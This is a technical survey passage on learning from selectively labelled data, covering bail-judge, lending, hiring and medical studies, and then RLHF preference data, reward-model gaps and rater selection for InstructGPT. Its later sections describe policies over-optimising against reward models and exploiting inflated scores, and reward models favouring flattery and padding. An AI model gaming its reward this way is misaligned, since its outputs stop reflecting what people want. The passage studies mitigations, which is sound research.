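In a simulation, the algorithm released the same share of defendants as the judges did, about 74 percent, but chose those with the lowest predicted risk. Failures fell from 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants, a reduction of 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the algorithm could jail 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures. These are upper estimates. The judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would release, so the researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the judges' private impressions carried no extra information about risk.

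Contraction checked this result without that assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped judges by leniency and compared judges who drew cases from the same courthouse at similar times, when assignment was close to random. The additional people whom the stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than being only the next-riskiest. Choosing them by the algorithm's ranking would have prevented more failures for the same number of detentions. This is stronger evidence of mistakes by judges than the 24.7 percent figure, but it covers only release rates that the lenient judges had reached.

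A judge who appears to predict badly might instead have another aim, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore examined other outcomes and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

Not all judges necessarily make these mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

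### What several judges can identify

Contraction evaluates a model that somebody has already trained. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the assignment of judges to train one. They treat the judge's identity, Z, as an instrumental variable, an economist's term for something that changes a decision but has no other connection to the outcome. The approach has three conditions:

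- Judges differ in whom they release, even among defendants with the same recorded features X.
- Among defendants with the same X, assignment to a judge is unrelated to hidden features and to the true outcome.
- The judge affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to release the defendant.

The second condition holds if assignment is random. Chen and colleagues treat the third as automatic, because in their set-up the true outcome is fixed and the decision only reveals it. In practice, the third condition could fail if some judges also imposed supervision that made people more likely to return to court.

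These conditions alone don't give a single answer. With one further assumption, the failure rate among all defendants with features X is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(S·Y, Z | X) / Cov(S, Z | X)

where S is 1 for a released defendant and Y is 1 for a failure to appear. With two judges, this equals the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases. Take the counts from the contraction example, but suppose that all the defendants now have identical records. The lenient judge has 20 more releases and 6 more failures, which gives 6/20, or 30 percent.

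The formula uses those extra releases to represent everyone with the same record. Chen and colleagues prove that this works if and only if the judge's effect on a defendant's chance of release is uncorrelated with the defendant's underlying risk. This condition holds if X contains everything that predicts the outcome, if the hidden features that sway judges are independent of those that affect the outcome, or if every judge adjusts the probability of release by the same amount in response to hidden features.

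In this example the condition must be false. Of the lenient judge's defendants, 18 are known to have failed to appear and 10 have unknown outcomes. Even if all 10 would have failed to appear, the overall rate would be 28 percent, which is below 30 percent. The strict judge has apparently jailed people who are riskier than average, as a competent judge should. The difference between the judges therefore mostly reflects risky defendants and overstates the risk of the whole group.

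Without the extra assumption, Chen and colleagues calculate a range for the failure-to-appear rate from each judge's cases, by supposing first that all the jailed defendants would have appeared in court and then that none would have. The lenient judge's range is 18 to 28 percent and the strict judge's is 12 to 42 percent. Because both judges receive random samples of the same population, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 18 and 28 percent. They prove that such bounds are tight, meaning that every value inside them is compatible with the data and the assumptions.

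Here the strict judge's cases don't narrow the range. A third judge with 80 releases and 20 failures would narrow it to between 20 and 28 percent. That judge released fewer people than the lenient judge but had more failures, so the two must disagree about which people to release. This kind of disagreement helps narrow the bounds, whereas contraction only requires judges to release different numbers of people.

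A range for the failure rate can be enough to make a prediction. If the true rate is between 18 and 28 percent, "will return" is the better guess anywhere in that range. If it is between 40 and 70 percent, the better guess depends on the true rate, but wrongly choosing "will return" could raise the error rate by up to 40 percentage points, compared with up to 20 for wrongly choosing "will fail". Chen and colleagues train their classifier to limit this worst-case loss, so it would be trained to predict failure here, but with little weight on the case.

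They tested the method on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned each application to one at random, and let the officers' decisions depend partly on a hidden feature related to repayment. Then they hid the outcomes of the applications the officers rejected. Inverse propensity weighting performed about as well as no correction. The methods that used officer assignment did better, and their advantage grew as the hidden feature became more important. Training on the bounds beat training on the exact formula, even when the formula's extra assumption was true. This may be because the formula divides by an estimated covariance, which makes it unstable when the covariance is small. The test shows that the method can work when assignment is random, but the researchers designed both the hidden feature and the officers.

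### Correcting accuracy and discrimination together

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use New York's bail judges to address discrimination as well as missing outcomes. They consider an algorithm discriminatory when its inputs differ systematically between groups of people who would behave the same way. For example, if heavier policing has given Black defendants longer arrest records than white defendants, a model that relies on arrests will score the Black defendants as riskier, even when everyone in both groups would return to court if released. They propose measuring such differences among people with the same potential outcome and removing them from the algorithm.

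This requires information about jailed defendants too. Judges may have held the two groups to different standards, so comparing only released defendants could miss or exaggerate discrimination. In earlier work on racial discrimination in bail decisions, the same economists looked at how misconduct among released defendants changes from stricter judges to more lenient ones, then extrapolated the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

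In the two-judge example, 17.1 percent of the strict judge's released defendants fail to appear, compared with 20 percent of the lenient judge's. A straight line through those points gives an estimate of 21.4 percent if everyone were released. That estimate is within the 18-to-28 percent bounds, but it depends on the trend staying straight. It implies that about a third of the ten people jailed by the lenient judge would have failed to appear, and the share would be higher if the trend became steeper near the end. Extrapolation is most credible when some judges already release nearly everyone.

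Arnold and colleagues find that correcting for the outcomes missing from the data lets their new algorithms eliminate the measured discrimination and predict misconduct more accurately. Fairness and accuracy can therefore improve together when selection distorts both.

### Why inconsistent decisions can help

Similar people can receive different decisions because they are randomly assigned to different judges, or because moods and other irrelevant influences affect the decisions. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that such noise can let an algorithm correct the bias of the people whose decisions it learned from.

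In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Suppose the stronger candidate would pass 60 percent of the time and the weaker one 30 percent, but the recruiter is biased towards the weaker. The recruiter picks the stronger candidate only when a random influence outweighs the bias. An engineer then trains an algorithm on data that record who passed an interview and mark everyone else as zero, including candidates who were never interviewed. The algorithm always chooses the type of candidate with the higher recorded success rate.

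| How often the recruiter picks the stronger candidate | Recorded success, stronger | Recorded success, weaker | Algorithm's choice | Actual pass rate, recruiter | Actual pass rate, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Weaker | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | Weaker | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Stronger | 42% | 60% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 15% | Stronger | 45% | 60% |

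With no noise, the algorithm copies the recruiter's bias exactly. A little noise makes outcomes worse, because the recruiter sometimes chose the stronger candidate by accident and the algorithm never does. Above a threshold, one-third in this example, the algorithm reverses the bias. The threshold is lower when the candidates differ more in quality, so a little noise can correct the most harmful biases. Cowgill also shows that removing all bias from the predictions would require the recruiter to choose at random. At 40 percent noise, for example, the stronger candidate is twice as likely to pass but looks only a third better in the recorded success rates.

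Much of this difficulty comes from treating candidates without an interview as failures. If the engineer recorded who had an interview, the pass rates among interviewed candidates would be 60 and 30 percent at any level of noise above zero. With no noise, the data would contain no interviews of stronger candidates, so the engineer would have no overlap.

The noise must also be unrelated to quality. A recruiter's choice can be informative when bad weather influenced it. But if the apparent noise is really something the recruiter noticed about the candidate, the interviewed candidates are no longer representative, and the analyst has the same problem as with the loan officer. Differences between randomly assigned judges meet this requirement more convincingly than differences between one judge's decisions, because the analyst can check how the court assigned cases.

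Cowgill tested the argument at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews, then let it override human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14 percent more likely to pass a face-to-face interview and receive an offer than those the screeners also chose. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer, and those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The interviewers didn't know how a candidate had been selected, so they couldn't favour the algorithm's choices.

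The gains came mainly from candidates whom screeners had treated in a biased but inconsistent way, including people without referrals or degrees from elite colleges. This supports Cowgill's explanation, because the training data contained enough accidental interviews of such people to reveal their quality. The model also implies that, because noisy decisions are hard to predict, an algorithm may do poorly when validated against historical data in the settings where it would improve most on human choices.

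### When all the experts agree

If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, neither leniency nor noise will reveal outcomes for that group. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the experts' agreement as a label. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are available for every case. If the decision that would reveal a case's outcome has a predicted chance below 5 percent, they add the case to the training data with the experts' implied prediction as its label. They can then reweight the remaining labelled cases if the other labels are missing at random.

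Researchers tested this approach on 83,311 referrals of 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the label is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years. That outcome is known only for investigated reports. The researchers added reports that call workers would predictably reject to the training data, labeled "no removal". This made no difference to overall performance, probably because few rejections were predictable enough to add.

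De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that experts correctly rejected many more cases. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the rejected ones, and the added labels fixed this. Testing on investigated reports alone would have hidden the problem. However, the fix worked because the data had been altered to make the experts right.

Agreement is also difficult to measure when only one expert has seen each case. If one doctor treats all the patients with a rare condition, a model can predict that doctor's decisions confidently even if colleagues would disagree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, therefore calculate how each prediction would change if the training data gave slightly more weight to one expert. They accept a confident prediction as consensus only if it doesn't depend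 heavily on one or a few people. On the hotline data, learning from consensus improved precision on cases that call workers considered high-risk but that the removal label didn't fully capture. This benefit is different from filling in missing outcomes, because a child can need help without needing to leave home, and the workers' decisions partly reflect that need.

Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. If doctors consistently dismiss a symptom in women and never order the relevant test, this method would label those women healthy and train the model to make the same mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that observed data can't establish whether the consensus is correct. They suggest comparing predictions across demographic groups to look for warning signs, but a difference between groups could reflect a real difference in risk, and equal predictions could still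 be wrong. To check the consensus, someone would have to test a few of the patients doctors usually leave untested.

In some cases that test would be unethical. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, where doctors may withdraw life support from patients they expect not to recover. Once such a patient dies, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right. If a dataset recorded these deaths as failures to recover, the doctors' predictions would look correct whether or not they were.

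*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) adds expert judgements of what would have happened under different treatment. These judgements are more specific than the treatment decision, which may also reflect the family's wishes, but they are still beliefs about outcomes that nobody saw. The paper argues that evaluating a model only on observed outcomes is insufficient here, and that the assumptions behind the standard corrections are hard to justify, because the missing labels depend on the same judgements the model is supposed to assist.

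### Using a known disease rate

Medical researchers often know how common a disease is, even when most people in a particular dataset haven't had a test. Balachandar and colleagues use that figure to limit what their model can infer about untested patients. Their model gives each person a risk score

r = X·β + U

where U represents everything relevant that the records omit. The chance of disease rises with r. The chance of a test also rises with r, and it can depend separately on recorded features, for example because a screening programme invites people above a certain age. Since U affects both disease and testing, the model allows labels to be missing not at random. Heckman's two-equation method is a special case.

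The model is hard to estimate from test results alone, because many combinations of hidden risk and testing behaviour fit them almost equally well. Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint sets the average disease rate in the whole population to a known value. Under the expertise constraint, certain features affect testing only through disease risk. For instance, a woman's height may be related to her risk of breast cancer, but doctors presumably don't order a mammogram because of height itself. On 200 artificial datasets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate, although the datasets followed the model's own assumptions.

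The test on real data used 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51 percent had a mammogram during a ten-year period, and 3 percent of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer, which is about 1.5 percent of the whole group. The overall rate estimated from national statistics was 2 percent, so untested women with cancer made up about 0.5 percent of the group, a rate of roughly 1 percent among the untested. Knowing the overall default rate had also helped in Crook and Banasik's lending data, but it only moved a cut-off there, whereas here the overall rate changes the estimated risk factors.

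British women normally receive invitations to screening from the age of 50, so those tested earlier tend to have unusually high risk. Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts established medical evidence. Adding the constraint removed the fall. The model also showed that women with high genetic risk had fewer tests than their risk warranted, perhaps because their doctors didn't have the genetic information.

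Balachandar and colleagues checked the predictions against later diagnoses. Among tested women, 6.0 percent of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8 percent of the lowest fifth. Among initially untested women who returned for a later visit, the rates were 4.1 and 1.6 percent. The AUC was 0.63 in both groups, which is modest but similar to that of established breast cancer models using comparable information. The researchers had also withheld family history of breast cancer from the model. Among the fifth of women with the highest estimated hidden risk, 15.6 percent had this history, compared with 7.5 percent of the lowest fifth, so the estimates of U captured at least some real information.

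The women who returned were a selected group, so their later diagnoses can't fully validate the predictions for all the untested women. The prevalence figure also has to match the population in the dataset. If the true rate among these women were 1.6 percent rather than 2 percent, the rate among the untested would be only about 0.1 percent, roughly a seventh of what a 2 percent overall rate implies.

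## Which prompts and answers get compared

A defendant's outcome goes missing because a judge decided to jail that defendant. Preference labels usually go missing for a more mundane reason: nobody wrote the prompt, or no model produced the answer. The chance that raters compare answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x is proportional to

P(x) · π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)

where P(x) is the chance that someone writes the prompt and π is the model that supplies both answers.

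A developer can compute exactly the probability π that its own model gives an answer, whereas nobody has a formula for how a judge decides whom to release. Sampling doesn't depend on what the rater will think, so if the developer assigns prompts to raters at random, the missing labels are missing at random. The remaining problem is a lack of overlap, because π is so small for most kinds of answer that they never appear.

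### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores. A reward model's scores for all those answers can therefore shift by the same amount and still fit the comparisons equally well. This offset does no harm when a policy chooses among those answers, but it can matter when a developer ranks answers to different prompts against each other. If the developer keeps only the top answers overall, offsets that the raters' judgements don't constrain may affect which prompts drop out.

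Answers that nobody sampled leave a more serious gap. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to minimising

the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference)

A reward model's training loss is an average that weights each pair of answers by how often raters compare it. A pair they never compare has zero weight, so the model can predict anything for it without increasing the loss.

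Chains of other comparisons can fill some of these gaps. If answer A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, each lead is 1 point, so A leads C by 2 points and should win 88 percent of the time, even if no rater ever compared A with C. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters compare code only with code, no chain links it to other domains, and there is no basis for comparing scores across them.

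The chain also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50 percent for every pair. If nobody compares C with A, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that A beats C 84 percent of the time, although the true figure is 30 percent. More labels for the same two pairs would not change that prediction.

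Comparisons also can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together. Suppose the reward is a · (citations) + b · (length), where each feature is 0 or 1, and every long answer in the dataset has citations and every short one has none. The data then determine only a + b. Reward models with (a, b) equal to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) fit equally well, but they give a long answer without citations a 27, 73 and 50 percent chance, respectively, of beating a short answer with citations.

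Pukdee and colleagues measure this kind of ambiguity with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two candidate reward functions, f and g, and divide their disagreement on the training comparisons by their disagreement on the answers the model will have to judge. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take:

min over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g)

Here Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to two compared answers. In the citation example, connectivity is zero because (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree on every training pair but disagree on the new one.

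Pukdee and colleagues tried the measure on real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested every model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and answers. The margin in the table is the typical gap between learned scores.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
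| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so they contain fewer comparisons like those in the test. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and the two datasets with the lowest connectivity scores don't rank in the same order on accuracy.

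### Overlap in features rather than texts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when a reward model can predict judgements that nobody made. They treat a prompt with two answers as a treatment in a medical trial and the rater's choice as the outcome. Each rater has a potential choice for every prompt and pair, but the data contain only the choice for the pair the rater saw. Three conditions together are enough to identify the rest:

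- The recorded label is the choice the rater would make when shown that prompt and pair (consistency).
- Nothing unrecorded affects both which pair a rater sees and which answer the rater prefers (no confounding).
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing (positivity, or overlap).

The third condition can't realistically be met for exact texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two conditions on features. A limited set of features must capture everything about the text that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have a nonzero chance of appearing. A reward model can then score a new text using what it learned from earlier texts with the same features.

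The combinations have to include features of the prompt. For example, a good summary is more concise than good creative writing, so the training data needs short and long answers to both kinds of request. The model must also discover the relevant features from the text, since nobody can list them all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that weaker conditions might be enough with data from several environments.

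Their first experiment weakened overlap between two features. UltraFeedback's answers have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. The researchers defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, labelled pairs accordingly, and gave the reward model only the text. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, which differed in how strongly an answer's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in following instructions. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

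| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. Conflicting pairs are harder even without correlation in training, probably because the two advantages partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward. But the correlation lowered accuracy by another 6.7 points on those pairs and only 1.7 on familiar ones, so a developer using ordinary held-out data would have noticed little wrong. The 0.6 row is the most realistic, since the correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63.

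The cause is a shortage of informative pairs, meaning pairs in which the two features favor different answers. If the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. That gives 50 percent at a correlation of 0, 30 percent at 0.6 and 14 percent at 0.9. Because some of these pairs remain, enough data would separate the features, which is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical failure rather than a failure of identification.

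Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for similar confusions in four existing reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other had no list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had no jargon.

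To isolate such features, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. On average, the correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The training data are a plausible but unproven explanation, because rewriting can alter other qualities too, and the new judges may have had different tastes from the original raters.

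Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on rewritten pairs, always labelling the inflated version as the loser. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their performance on a general reward-model benchmark held steady. These pairs improve overlap by supplying combinations that ordinary sampling rarely produces. But someone has to suspect a feature before building pairs for it, and the fixed label is wrong whenever people prefer the longer or more structured version.

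### When people write the prompts they judge

When the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers, their aims affect both the prompt and the judgments, much as the loan officer's hunch affected who got a loan and predicted who would repay. If those aims aren't recorded, the labels are no longer missing at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this using HH-RLHF. Raters judged answers for helpfulness in the part of that dataset made up of requests for assistance, and for harmlessness in the part made up of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

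Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels to show how each part would look under the other aim. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary the share of training cases in which the prompt type matched the rater's aim, from 50 percent, where the two are unrelated, to 100 percent. Each training set had 30,000 cases. They compared three reward models:

- The base model receives the aim as one more input alongside the text.
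- The multihead model converts the text into a shared set of features, then scores those features with a separate output for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the aim from the shared features, and trains the features to make that prediction fail. The purpose is to remove clues about the prompt type that the model could mistake for reasons to prefer an answer.

The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt designed to provoke harm.

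| Training cases where prompt matches aim | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the share of matched cases in the training data rose from 50 to 80 percent, the multihead model lost 4.3 points and the adversarial model lost 2.4, so adversarial training prevented nearly half of the loss. At 100 percent there were no mismatched cases, and every model scored below 55 percent. Accuracy on matched cases meanwhile rose, from 66.3 to 68.4 percent for the adversarial model, so the model would have seemed to be improving in a test on data like the training set.

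The adversarial model needs the rater's aim as an input, both in training and when it scores an answer, but it doesn't need the type of each prompt. Chat logs don't normally record the rater's aim. Pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal hidden types of rater, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices or inferring their aims from other information. They regard random assignment of prompts and answers across a representative population as the gold standard.

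### Policy training moves towards unlabelled answers

Training moves the policy away from the answers that raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting problem the reward-model generalization gap, which is the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers.

Choosing the highest score favours answers that the reward model has overrated. For example, a reward model might score 100 answers of equal true quality. Ninety are of familiar kinds, which it scores with a typical error of 0.1, and ten are of unfamiliar kinds, which it scores with a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring familiar answer will score about 0.25 above its true quality on average, and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one about 1.5 above. The winner will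 usually be an unfamiliar answer with an inflated score, even though the model scores 90 of the 100 answers accurately.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against them. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but beyond some point their gold scores fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that later research found a similar trend in methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

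More comparisons of the original model's answers don't necessarily solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited data from the original model give the best fit for that model's answers, not for the current policy's. The same problem occurs in the straight-line example from lending.

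Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons by how much more likely the current policy is to produce both answers:

weight = [π_now(y₁ | x) · π_now(y₂ | x)] / [π_old(y₁ | x) · π_old(y₂ | x)]

If each answer in a pair has become ten times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 100. Unlike a lender, the developer can calculate these weights exactly. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so overlap formally holds, but in practice an answer with a probability of one in a billion will have no labelled examples. Ackermann and colleagues derive an error bound that grows with the largest weight. They retrained the reward model in stages, without new labels, and got better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

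### The drift penalty

If training with the KL penalty reaches the optimum, the resulting policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

An answer whose score is 1 point too high becomes e^(1/β) times more likely relative to the others. Suppose such an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model, and all other answers have equal scores. Its chance rises to about three in a million with β = 1, to 2 percent with β = 0.1, and to over 99 percent with β = 0.05.

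The penalty thus works by keeping rare answers rare, and it can fail abruptly as β falls. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations often use β values between 0.01 and 0.1. The effect also depends on the scale of the scores and on when training stops. The penalty restrains good and bad departures from the starting model alike, because it doesn't depend on how well the labels support a particular score.

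### Pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic method lowers an answer's score in proportion to how uncertain that score is. In the example with 100 answers, subtracting twice the typical error would leave the best familiar answer at about 0.05 and the best unfamiliar one at about −0.5. The method would then usually pick a familiar answer, but it also passes over unfamiliar answers that really are better.

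One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Suppose three models score a familiar answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one −0.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The unfamiliar answer has the higher average, 1.5 to 1.0. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two cautious alternatives to averaging, which are to take the lowest score or to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Here the familiar answer ranks higher under the first rule, and also under the second if the multiple is 1. However, models can agree and still be wrong. If length and citations always occur together in the data, for example, all three models may mistakenly credit length.

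Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual answers using a single reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts the error from the reward.

They tested it on best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers and the reward model picks one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, first at the best value of N and then at N = 512.

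| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Without the penalty, the reward model did worse on all three tests when it had more answers to choose from. The penalty greatly reduced this decline, but on the last two tests, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked best. Part of the benefit therefore came from overriding a poor reward model. Typicality may also be a better guide to correct answers in reasoning problems than to good answers in tasks where the best work is unusual.

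### Fresh comparisons

A developer can also collect new comparisons to label the unlabelled answers that the penalties discourage. The developer samples answers from the current policy, has raters compare them, updates the policy and repeats. The new labels cover the kinds of answer the policy now produces, including those it has learned to exploit.

Kim and colleagues analyse this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the recorded choices. Their coverage number, C, is larger when the starting model's answers vary too little in features that matter to the target policy. In the worst case, reaching an error of ε using only the starting model's answers takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons. Sampling from each updated policy instead takes roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε) comparisons, where R limits how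 far the target can be from the starting policy.

Ignoring constants, with C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons versus about 5,000. The first batch must still be large because it comes from the starting model. Later batches are more informative, once training on the first has moved the policy closer to the target. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that preferences depend linearly on known features.

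Kim and colleagues also found an advantage for fresh comparisons, though a smaller one, in an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model, correcting for length. Before this training, the model won 32.0 percent of the time. Three passes over a fixed set of comparisons raised this to 41.3 percent, and three rounds of fresh comparisons raised it to 45.4 percent. Another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment shows the value of labelling new answers but not whether the labels reflected what people want.

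Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with labels from a gold reward model, which let them measure over-optimisation directly. Over-optimisation generally declined from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest, likely in part because the older pairs still constrain scores for answers the policy might return to. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also robust, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

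Sampling from the current policy still yields no labels for answers the policy never gives, and it doesn't change which prompts people write. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address changes in prompts by training for an unfavourable mix of them. Kim and colleagues propose taking half of each batch from the current policy and half from prompts and answers chosen in advance to vary widely in their features. In their theoretical setting, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Applying it to language would be harder, because the calculation requires a suitable spread of answers for every prompt. Like Monedo's randomly approved loans, the chosen half would provide labels for cases the current policy leaves out.

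## Which raters are hired and which judgements are dropped

The labels in a preference dataset also depend on who does the comparing. A developer recruits raters, usually through an outside company, and tests them. It may later dismiss raters whose judgements look odd, let the others skip some items, and discard pairs on which they disagree. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists agreement with other raters on the same item and agreement with experts as standard tests of a rater. Both tests use a rater's answers to decide whether that rater's answers will count. Selection therefore depends on the outcome, and the labels are missing not at random.

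### How OpenAI chose its raters in 2022

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers describe the hiring in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They took on about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after scoring applicants on four criteria:

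- how often the applicant and the researchers flagged the same texts as sensitive
- how closely the applicant's rankings of answers matched the researchers' rankings
- how well the applicant wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups the applicant felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75 percent agreement on the first two criteria and 6 out of 7 on the third. They added the fourth criterion because they wanted a team that could cover many groups, but they could not legally hire on demographic criteria.

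Seventy-five percent may have been a demanding cut-off. In an earlier OpenAI summarization project, researchers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. If the screening questions were equally hard, an applicant who shared the researchers' views could easily have missed the cut-off.

Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Nearly 90 percent had a bachelor's or master's degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent, and Americans 17 percent. About half the team didn't reply, so these figures come from a selected sample. OpenAI gave no figures for the applicants it rejected, so readers can't separate the effect of the screening test from that of recruiting through two companies.

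OpenAI checked whether its results depended on the raters it had chosen. It hired a second group from the same companies without a screening test, and these raters also greatly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened raters, so screening had not produced a group that agreed more. The researchers also divided the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the fifth group with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose judgements were in the training data.

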